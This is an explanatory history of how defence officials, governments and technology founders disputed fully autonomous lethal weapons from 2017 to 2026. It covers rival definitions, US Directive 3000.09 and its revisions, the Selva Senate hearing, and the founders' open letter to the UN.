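# How defence technologists divided over fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2017

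## What counted as a fully autonomous weapon in 2017

A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, and campaigners call it a killer robot. In 2017 the people who design, buy, test and command military technology disagreed in public about whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. Some thought no armed force should allow this. Others expected a country that refused to allow it to lose to one that did, and some believed a machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would.

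Governments were having the same argument under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. They had met on the subject in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2017 they held the first session of a formal expert group. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that nineteen states wanted a pre-emptive ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted one too. Most other states said they were still working out what greater autonomy in weapons would mean. That answer was convenient for some of them, but it was also fair, because states had not agreed which weapons the talks were about. A speaker might mean anything from a thinking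 robot soldier to a missile launcher that had been in service for thirty years.

### The six steps of an attack

Any attack has six steps, whether people or machines carry them out: searching an area, detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it for attack (ahead of others, if there are several), firing, and assessing whether the shot worked. By 2017 engineers had built machines that could do each step, or at least help with it.

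Radars, infrared cameras and sonars had been searching for and detecting targets for decades, but identifying them was harder. Identification relied on automatic target recognition, software that dated from the 1970s and still worked on its original principle, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. The computer checked whether what the sensor picked up matched a signature in a stored library. The criteria were crude, such as a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or radio emissions, or a submarine's sound. Only robotic sentry guns used the software on people, and they could tell that a target was human but not whether it was a soldier or a farmer. Bad weather or a cluttered background sharply raised the rate of false detections.

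The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, can select targets. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its current path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is between two preset limits. If several objects meet these criteria, weapons of this type generally engage the most imminent threat. The same computer can then fire the gun. A navy could use an unarmed surveillance aircraft, such as the MQ-4C Triton, to assess the result afterwards.

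No machine could make the judgments that the law of war requires when identifying and selecting targets. Targeting software could not establish whether a soldier was too badly wounded to fight, whether civilians were standing behind him, or whether the military gain was worth their lives. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that was out of service by 2017, came closest, as it reportedly recognised raised arms as a sign of surrender.

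### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which coordinates the campaign for a ban, set out terms for the human's role, and SIPRI and many others adopted them. A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop can watch attacks and stop them. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop attacks once the weapon is running.

Suppose the radar of a missile battery guarding an air base picks up an object 40 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre per second. (The numbers are illustrative.) The crew has 40 seconds before it arrives. In all three modes, the computer first measures the object's speed and course and sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When it gets no answer, it shows the object on the screen as a hostile missile. These queries can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. The missing answer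 does not prove that the object is hostile, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder would not answer either.

With a human in the loop, the launcher waits for an operator to approve the launch. She looks at the track and perhaps compares it with the known flight paths of civilian aircraft. If she is still unsure after 40 seconds, the missile hits the base. With a human on the loop, the computer launches an interceptor when the object is, say, 25 seconds away, unless the operator forbids it in the 15 seconds before that. With a human out of the loop, the hardware is the same, but nobody is at the console, or the cable to it is dead, and the battery launches at whatever fits the profile until it runs out of interceptors.

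The battery detects and identifies targets the same way in every mode, but the modes differ in whether it can launch while the operator hesitates. It can if the operator is on the loop, but not if the operator is in the loop.

The modes can be very close in engineering terms. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* reported that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, described an Israeli experiment to an Army conference in August 2016. A tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret to aim at the source, and waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," Kendall said.

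Supervision can also be nominal. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets just before they hit a tank, must fire so quickly that no crew could approve or veto a shot. One German model reacts in less than a thousandth of a second. The crew can switch the system off if something goes wrong, so they could be described almost equally well as on the loop or out of it.

Air-defence systems in 2017 offered in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes, both with a human supervisor. The Super aEgis II, a gun turret from the South Korean firm DODAAM, also offered an out-of-the-loop mode. DODAAM had first designed the turret to go through the whole sequence alone, with a speech system to question and warn anyone it detected. Prospective buyers reportedly worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the firm added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give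 the order to shoot. DODAAM says every customer has chosen that mode. If the firm's account is accurate, military customers asked for less autonomy than its engineers had offered.

### What was already in service

Weapons that could fire without a human's approval had existed for decades by 2017. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the earliest automatic air-defence system during the Second World War. Aegis and Patriot came up most often in the American debate. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot is a land-based missile defence system that shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Its mode of engagement depends on how threatening and how close the incoming object is. A commander decides to activate each system and can stop it.

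Estimates of how many countries owned similar systems varied. Paul Scharre, who had worked on policy at the Pentagon before joining the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number at over thirty in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons* (2017). SIPRI found 89. The counts probably differ because Scharre was counting defensive weapons with a mode that engages incoming threats automatically, while SIPRI's map also includes "semi-automatic" air defences.

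Unlike these weapons, which all protect something and mostly shoot at other weapons, the Israeli Harpy goes out to find radars and attack them. It is a loitering weapon, a cross between a drone and a missile. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had put great effort into destroying Syrian-type air defences of radars and missiles. The crew sets the Harpy's route and search area before launch. When it arrives, it uses a seeker that detects radar emissions to search for the right kind of radar, then dives into it "without further human permission", as Scharre put it. If it can't find its preferred targets, it can go on to secondary ones, and if it finds none of those either, it destroys itself. A later model, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours. Israel had sold the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China had reportedly copied it.

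A radar set is easy to recognise by its emissions, and there are seldom crowds around one. Operators seem to have limited full autonomy to such targets. The Harop, a descendant of the Harpy, can operate fully autonomously or with a human in the loop. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a human in the loop when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 against artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers. Germany, Britain and the United States had all begun loitering weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but none of the projects got beyond development. Money, technical problems and the controversy over machine targeting all contributed, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

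Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to put numbers on the whole field. They collected 381 military systems with some autonomous function, in service or under development in twelve countries: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, South Korea, India, Japan and five in western Europe. That was the tally in April 2017. It is not a count of autonomous weapons, since 195 of the 381 carried no weapon at all and another 11 were unclear, which leaves 175 armed systems. The commonest autonomous function was getting about. In 154 systems, autonomy served some part of targeting, and those 154 break down like this:

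| What the machine did in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helped a human, who decided whether to fire | 50 |
| Could engage a target without a human's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helped a human, and possibly fired by itself (sources unclear) | 31 |
| Found targets from an unarmed platform | 24 |

Most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, usually under human supervision. Only four, all Israeli, were loitering weapons in operational use that could find and attack a target on their own.

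These figures may not be fully reliable. The researchers drew on trade guides, newspapers, company websites, press releases, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system, often failed to find them, and graded each entry for reliability. Manufacturers tend to advertise autonomy while armies tend to keep quiet about it, so some errors overstate autonomy and others understate it. SIPRI called the dataset non-comprehensive. It also left out guided missiles and torpedoes, saying they would have needed a separate study, although some of the hardest cases are missiles.

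### Three definitions

In 2017, the official US definition was the one in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still qualifies if an operator is watching and can override it, because the definition depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross used much the same definition, based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

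At the Geneva meeting of November 2017, the Netherlands offered a narrower definition, which The Cipher Brief's *Legal Limbo Leaves Killer Robots Off-Leash* quoted. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that the attack "cannot be stopped by human intervention". This excludes supervised air defences, because a person can stop them, but includes the Harpy. It also means that even a fully autonomous weapon requires a human decision to deploy it. Eighty-six countries took part in the meeting, which ended without agreement on any definition.

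Britain's military doctrine of August 2017, by contrast, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction", able to perceive its surroundings and choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. A stricter Ministry of Defence wording, quoted by the trade site Airforce Technology, required a machine to be "self-aware" and to match a human's understanding of a situation. No weapon at the time came close to meeting this standard.

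The British text drew on a distinction many engineers make between automated machines, which follow preset rules, and autonomous ones, which work out for themselves how to achieve what their commander wants. Target recognition software is automated in this sense, as Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledge, because it matches templates and cannot deliberate. The Pentagon's science advisers, the Defense Science Board, had been even more dismissive in 2012. They called trying to define levels of autonomy a waste of time and money, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist any more than "fully autonomous sailors, airmen, or marines".

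Such a definition becomes a problem when a government bases policy on it. Britain's position was that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. If the term covers only machines that understand intent, that promise has no practical effect. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made this objection in evidence to the House of Lords, which Airforce Technology quoted. He agreed with the ministry that such machines were unlikely to exist soon, if ever. But he argued that setting "science fiction" requirements encourages people to conclude that the weapons are far away and that nobody needs to think about their effect on war or how to regulate them, while other governments defined the weapons in a way that fitted what laboratories were building.

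A parliamentary committee agreed with Sharkey in April 2018. It found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments, according to *Killer robots*, a campaign briefing by Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) for the United Nations Association – UK. The government replied in June that it had no plans to change the definition. Sharkey seems to have had the stronger argument, because a person under fire from a Harpy-like weapon is in the same position whether or not the weapon understands its orders.

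The choice of definition also determined what the two camps had to argue about. Under the American definition, autonomous weapons had been in service for decades, so the sensible questions were which ones to keep and under what limits. The British definition covered no existing weapons, which left nothing to ban and no hurry. The Cipher Brief reported that the United States and Russia told the Geneva meeting it was too soon to negotiate on weapons that did not yet exist. That position is hard to reconcile with Washington's own directive, which counted some existing weapons as autonomous.

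Scharre thought it "generally hopeless" to separate automatic, automated and autonomous systems, and preferred to ask which functions a machine performs by itself. SIPRI recommended the same approach to the diplomats. The approach is useful for understanding a weapon but less so for drafting a treaty, which has to specify what it prohibits.

### The seeker and the shell

At an Army conference in 2016, two officials gave examples that are hard to classify under these definitions. Kendall's was a missile with a smart seeker. Someone fires it at an area of a few hundred square metres, roughly the size of a tennis court, where it picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it. "Is that meaningful human control or not?" he asked. He had just mistakenly described meaningful human control as Pentagon policy. That is the campaigners' phrase. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment",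 a looser standard that does not require a person to approve each attack.

Britain already had a seeker like the one Kendall presented as a puzzle, in its Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. The missile can search an area that its operator has marked out in advance and attack armoured vehicles there, and it reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings by their radar image. The operator can guide it with a laser, but otherwise it works on its own after launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen called it the only guided munition then in operation with some autonomy in selecting targets. British doctrine, however, recognised no existing weapon as autonomous.

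General David Perkins, who ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, replied to Kendall that autonomy was not completely new. An artillery round is autonomous once it has left the tube, he said, and if a school bus drives in front of it, "I can't do anything about it." Commanders deal with this risk before they fire by studying where civilians are likely to be, how powerful the weapon is and how often it misses, and by writing rules of engagement accordingly. Perkins expected to go through "all the same processes" with far more autonomous weapons.

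Neither his shell nor Kendall's seeker can be called back, but they differ in how the target is chosen. The gunner picked the spot where the shell will land, and the bus is in danger because it strayed there. The seeker compares the objects in its patch and selects one. If it mistakes the bus for an armoured vehicle, it will steer towards the bus, which a shell never does. The analogy therefore fails as a definition. It works better as an account of a commander's duty, because with either weapon all the human judgment comes before the shot and has to hold until impact. For a shell, that means a short flight to a known point. A seeker searching an area the size of a tennis court still requires only a modest guess. With a weapon that can search for nine hours, the commander has to predict who will be where that afternoon, and the comparison with artillery offers little reassurance.

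Put the three wordings next to the four weapons and they come apart:

| Weapon | United States (2012) | Netherlands (2017) | Britain (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, crew watching | Autonomous, under supervision | No, the crew can stop it | No |
| Harpy after launch | Autonomous | Yes | No |
| Kendall's seeker | Semi-autonomous if a human had already chosen that group of vehicles, otherwise autonomous | Yes, if nobody can call it off | No |
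| Perkins's shell | No, it selects nothing | No, it selects nothing | No |

### The same quarrel in 2026

The core of the American wording has held up best. *Warfare* (2026), an entry in a reference work on artificial intelligence, defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation, but acknowledges that on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons differ by degree. Its example is a sentry gun that a commander can switch on and off. According to the entry, the switch does not put the commander on the loop, because the gun picks its own targets as long as it is on. However, the entry classes on-the-loop weapons as "semi-autonomous", whereas the Pentagon would call them autonomous.

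Campaigners have moved to a broader test. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, in *Increasing Complexity* (2023), asks whether a weapon applies force because of what its sensors detect, without a person deciding on the specific target, time and place. Newer decision-support systems are not formally autonomous weapons, because they recommend targets to a human, who then orders the strike. But SIPRI warned in June 2025 that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how armies use them.

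In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still started from the premise that no one agrees on what the term means. Less than two months later, the expert group in Geneva agreed on a characterisation: weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. The group reached this agreement almost nine years after its first session, and the result is close to the Pentagon's 2012 definition.

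## The dispute inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's 2012 definition came with a procedure for approving weapons. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November of that year. Paul Scharre had led the group that drafted it, according to an annotated edition of the directive's successor, published by his think tank, CNAS (2023). Many people who later discussed the directive, including a senator and a serving colonel, wrongly believed that it forbade a machine to kill unless a human approved the attack.

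### How Directive 3000.09 worked

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define "appropriate". It excluded cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, and manually guided munitions.

Three kinds of weapon could go through the ordinary procurement rules. The first was the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets or groups of targets that a human has selected. If it was mounted on a drone, it had to be unable to select its own targets when the radio link failed. A missile that finds its target after launch also counted as semi-autonomous if its crew followed procedures to maximise the chance that the seeker would detect only the targets they had chosen. Kendall's seeker could therefore count as semi-autonomous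 or not, depending on the crew's procedures.

The second kind was a human-supervised autonomous weapon that defended a crewed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks. It could not select people as targets. The third was an autonomous weapon that used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming, against equipment.

Every other autonomous weapon needed the approval of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces fielded it.

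At the first stage the three officials mostly examined a design and plans. The design had to leave room for human judgment and guard against malfunction and hijacking. If the weapon could not finish its attack within the time its operator intended, it had to stop or request instructions. The officials also needed a plan for realistic tests and a preliminary review by lawyers. By the second stage, testers had to have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and the lawyers had to have finished their review. Operators needed adequate training and controls they could readily understand. If a military need was urgent, the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive every requirement except the legal review.

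Here is how these rules would have applied to some familiar kinds of weapon, had the United States been developing them from scratch:

| Weapon | Approval needed under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|
| Missile battery in automatic mode, defending a crewed base while an operator watches | Ordinary procurement rules |
| Missile whose seeker picks a tank from a group that a human has selected | Ordinary procurement rules |
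| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Ordinary procurement rules |
| Loitering weapon that hunts for radars and destroys them | Three senior officials, twice |
| Gun turret that selects and shoots people, even with a supervisor | Three senior officials, twice |

The written rules did not forbid even the turret. They allowed a machine to choose which people to shoot if it had the required official approvals, a good deal of testing and a favourable legal review.

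The belief that the directive required a human in the loop was hard to dispel. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's office for countering drones. In February 2021 he said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS judged him "simply wrong". The mistake is understandable, because the department's leaders had often talked as if the rule existed.

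### Carter, Work, Kendall and the Army

By 2016 the people arguing publicly about autonomous weapons also ran the approval procedure. Carter, who had signed the directive, was now Secretary of Defense. Frank Kendall, as Under Secretary for Acquisition, was responsible for one of the three approvals, and Robert Work, as Deputy Secretary, could grant the waiver.

Work was the architect of the Third Offset, a strategy that relied heavily on autonomy to keep America's technological lead. He expected people working with machines to make better decisions than machines working alone, but he did not claim to know what would happen if that turned out to be false. *Ground Robotics*, a slide presentation by Scharre, quotes a question Work asked in May 2016. If competitors "go to Terminators", he asked, and the Terminators turn out to decide faster, "even if they're bad", how would the United States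 respond?

Kendall took up that question at the Army conference in August 2016 where he described the Israeli tank. He said Work might be right about human and machine teams, but he did not know for how long. Computers kept improving, and "the trend is certainly against us", meaning humans. Software spreads easily, so he assumed other countries would end up with comparable autonomy. He feared they would use it more ruthlessly, and an army that worries less about killing civilians can decide more quickly.

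Kendall knew the technology could make mistakes. Breaking Defense reported that he told the audience about an advanced image-recognition program that had described a baby holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat. He also wanted to use robots to find the enemy, which had little to do with whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. The Army still sent people with rifles down trails to do this, and he could not see why it had to.

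Three Army leaders answered him that day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's second-ranking civilian and an Iraq veteran, said American soldiers protect people and do not take civilian deaths lightly. He granted that competitors and terrorists had different values, but said the Army would not compromise its values. General Dennis Via, who ran the Army Materiel Command, said the rules of war still applied and war still had a "human dimension". General David Perkins, who gave the answer about the artillery shell and the school bus, seemed much less troubled by autonomy than the other two, as long as commanders kept the checks they already used.

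All three replies were about how the Army ought to behave. As quoted, they barely addressed the question Kendall had raised of what would happen to an army that behaved that way when its enemy did not.

The Pentagon then softened what Kendall had said. Its spokesman, Mark Wright, wrote to Breaking Defense that Kendall "never suggested that the department should or would change our policies or values". Wright said Kendall had only observed that American care for civilians might become a disadvantage against enemies who automated their weapons without such care. Kendall had indeed not proposed a new policy, but he had said that others were going to automate firing and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't". His audience could reasonably have taken that as an argument for doing it.

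Carter sounded much firmer. In September 2016, two reporters asked him about autonomy on his flight home from visiting technology companies in Austin and San Francisco. Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? ‘Never,’ Defense Secretary Carter Says* quotes him as saying that "there will never be true autonomy" in the use of force, because human beings would be involved. The article adds "in the loop" in brackets, so that phrase appears to be the reporter's.

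A reporter asked whether this amounted to unilateral disarmament if Russia and China did the opposite. Carter compared a machine to a subordinate. He said that whether you send a junior commander, a piloted aircraft or an autonomous system, you want it to use the information it finds on the spot. You make this lawful, he said, by giving orders and instructions beforehand that keep whatever follows within the law of war and American doctrine.

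Carter's promise of "never" sounded like a ban, but his explanation was much weaker and close to the directive he had signed four years earlier. If orders given in advance count as human judgment, even the Harpy could qualify. Carter also thought politics would settle the matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop* quotes him at another event: "I'm certain our public will insist on a human being involved".

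The Defense Science Board had recently published a study of autonomy that called for immediate action to develop it. The board took no position on whether weapons should be allowed to kill without a human in the loop, but it wanted people, or other machines, to be able to step in when something went wrong, "as it will sooner or later". It also wanted each machine to keep a permanent record of the reasoning behind its actions.

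### The hearing of 18 July 2017

General Paul Selva, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, had given the problem its popular name, the "Terminator conundrum". In August 2016 he said that a robot able to decide whether to harm an adversary was already "here", though "not terribly refined". He had also said that the military was unwilling to build tools that would absolve people of that decision. He called this a "bright line" and worried about getting dangerously close to it.

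By July 2017, Jim Mattis had replaced Carter as Secretary of Defense. That month Selva went before the Senate Armed Services Committee, seeking a second term. The exchange that made the news takes up about four of the 88 pages in the committee's transcript, *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017). Most of the transcript concerns North Korea, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and the state of the forces.

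Selva had already spoken in favour of automation that morning. He told Senator King that computer networks needed machines to defend them against other machines, and called this "an absolute requirement". He told Senator Warren that the department was working with Silicon Valley companies on software for automatic target recognition. The directive did not prevent either, because it did not cover cyber systems and it allowed software to identify targets as long as a human selected them.

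Senator Gary Peters of Michigan first asked how far the armed services had progressed in autonomy and robotics. Selva said he had to be careful in public because details could expose opponents' weaknesses and the tools the United States hoped to use against them. Speaking generally, he said that what artificial intelligence could do for the speed and accuracy of command was "very compelling". He said the same of what robots could do in a complex battle, above all in space and cyberspace, where machines deal with other machines and speed matters most.

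Peters then got two things wrong about Directive 3000.09. He said that the Department of Defense had stated it would not allow any machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the decision-making loop, and that the directive was due to expire later that year. As first issued, the directive required officials to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, by November 2017. If they did none of these, it would expire in November 2022. The department had removed that clause on 8 May 2017, ten weeks before the hearing, in an amendment that it described as administrative.

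Peters asked for an update on the renewal and for Selva's view of reports that Russia meant to build weapons with neural networks that could identify and attack targets. He said that adversaries often did not consider the moral questions that Americans did.

Selva predicted "a raucous debate in the Department" about whether to drop the requirement that humans be involved in the decision to take lethal action. He was "an advocate for keeping that restriction", because American forces "take our values to war" and the law of war requires them to act proportionately and discriminate between targets. He did not think it reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He said the United States would still have to study such weapons to find and exploit their vulnerabilities. But he wanted to keep the ethical rules of war in place, "lest we unleash on humanity a set of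 ..." that nobody knows how to control. He thought that prospect was far off but needed attention now.

It is unclear which restriction Selva wanted to keep, because the one Peters described was not in the directive. He may have meant the department's practice or a firm limit of his own. He may also have accepted the senator's summary without checking it, as many other people did.

Press coverage made Selva's position less clear. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* had him "admitting" that there was a raucous debate, but in the transcript he predicts one. The article also said that he had called Kendall's argument "very compelling". He had used those words in answer to Peters's earlier question, about the capabilities of artificial intelligence and robots, and in his exchange with Peters he mentioned neither Kendall nor any case for removing humans.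 The article made Selva seem torn between two camps, whereas the transcript shows that he was enthusiastic about the technology and opposed to letting it decide whom to kill.

Selva said that "publicly" officials should all be advocates for keeping the ethical rules of war, and the article's author found the word "publicly" interesting. It might hint that some officials talked differently in private, or it might equally be a general choosing his words with care in an open hearing.

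### From the hearing to the 2023 revision

The debate that Selva predicted did not change the directive for more than five years, though officials may well have argued over the policy during that time. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists three versions: the 2012 original, an amendment of May 2017 and a revision of January 2023.

Work and Kendall both moved closer to accepting autonomous weapons, or at least said so more plainly. Work became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president in 2021 not to support a global ban. The commission held that properly tested autonomous weapons could be lawful if a human commander or operator authorised their use. Kendall returned to government as Secretary of the Air Force. In May 2024 he rode in an F-16 flown by software, and said afterwards that not having such technology was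 a security risk.

Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the new directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the two stages of review, but changed the reviewers. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the post Selva had held, now had to approve a weapon at both stages. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also had to approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

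Some of the rules became looser. A supervised defensive weapon no longer had to stand at the base it protected, since it could now defend the base through a network. It could also protect drones and uncrewed ships without senior review, provided that it attacked only equipment. Other rules became tighter:

- A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode now needed senior review, unless one of the other exemptions applied.
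- An approved weapon needed a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets changed so much that the old approval no longer covered it.
- A weapon had to keep its attack within the area that its operator intended, as well as within the intended time.
- Any artificial intelligence had to follow the department's ethical principles of 2020, which require people to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

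The rule on fresh reviews may matter most in the long run, because engineers can change what a weapon attacks by changing its software. Without the rule, the original approval could still cover the altered weapon.

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, had said the previous May that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. When the new text was released, Breaking Defense reported that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and criticised it for that reason. It acknowledged that the department was serious about having rules, but called them an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers.

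### The policy changes of 2026

Bigger changes began in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the guide to how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon did not announce the new edition or publish it, though it is unclassified. Bloomberg first described the changes, in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from "human in the loop" systems, where a person starts each action, to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

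The chapter then goes further, warning that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Ten years earlier, a spokesman had hurried to explain that Kendall was not suggesting anything of the kind, but a version of his worry was now in official doctrine.

The doctrine forecasts that a need may arise, but it does not itself approve any weapon. It also says that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas", that forces must avoid over-relying on its output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. The new edition adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It came a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed an estimated 120 children, although the Joint Staff said the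 revision had taken several years.

Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be true of what American forces were doing with AI, but it repeats Peters's mistake about policy, because the directive still did not require a human in the loop.

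On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year after that. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promised systems that were "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability.

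Neither text specifies what the update should change, so commentators had to guess. The Small Wars Journal (2026) called the revision the pivotal near-term task and suggested it might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) said the revision could signal a major change in policy. It also cited an order to end contracts with AI companies that wanted to limit how the government used their products. The AI company Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon by insisting that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

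The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the department met it. An early December article that describes the department's plans for autonomous warfare does not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence because the article is about something else.

The department had been reorganising quickly. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that in July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the department's leadership. On 30 September he announced a plan for a much larger Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

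*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the one-page timetable that followed on 30 November. The team setting up the command must nominate its first commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, doesn't specify how much those systems may decide for themselves. But officers who must field drones within months will have little patience for a review that needs three senior signatures on two occasions.

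A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, and the team planned to confer with Congress by the end of December about the command's powers. Under the memo, if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

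## The technology founders' letter and the arms makers

About five weeks after General Selva's hearing, company founders joined the argument. At a conference in Melbourne on 21 August 2017, Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, released an open letter to the CCW. Its 116 signatories had founded robotics and AI companies in 26 countries. Elon Musk was the most famous. Others included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks.

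The CCW's expert group was due to hold its first session in Geneva that day, but the UN had cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions. Walsh complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the talks had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars".

### What the founders asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of advanced technology, hosts the founders' letter, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The founders welcomed the expert group and offered it technical advice from their engineers. They asked governments to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians from misuse of the weapons, and to avoid destabilising effects. They warned that despots and terrorists could turn such weapons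 on innocent people and that hackers could make them misbehave. They closed by asking governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

The letter does not contain the word "ban". The word comes from the university's press release, which said the founders were urging the UN to "ban their use internationally", and many headlines repeated it. Morris (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect", although his own article was headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. On UNSW's later web page, *Open Letter to UN*, the number of signatories has grown to 137 and the summary no longer mentions a ban.

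Walsh wanted a ban, like the existing ones on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. So did several other signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But a founder who would have settled for inspections or a code of conduct could have signed the same text in good faith. Walsh had also helped to organise an earlier letter, in 2015. *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (Sailhan, 2016) reports that it called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The researchers of 2015 had therefore asked for more than the companies did two years later, and the companies made no promise about their own products.

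The Australian Science Media Centre collected reactions from experts that day, including Anthony Finn, who directed the Defence and Systems Institute at the University of South Australia. Finn argued that the law of war requires reasonableness, not perfection, so autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. He wanted rules on when armed forces might use such weapons and who is accountable for violations. His view conflicts with the press release, but he could have accepted most of the letter.

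### Who signed and who did not

The list of signatories gives names, job titles and countries but not customers, so it is not enough to classify every firm as military or civilian. Many plainly had little to do with war. The signatories included the founders of Universal Robots, which makes robotic arms for factories, Aldebaran, which made the humanoid Pepper, and Cafe X, which sells coffee made by a robot. A ban on autonomous weapons would have cost these companies nothing and might have helped them. Bengio said he signed partly because such weapons would hurt the development of AI's good applications.

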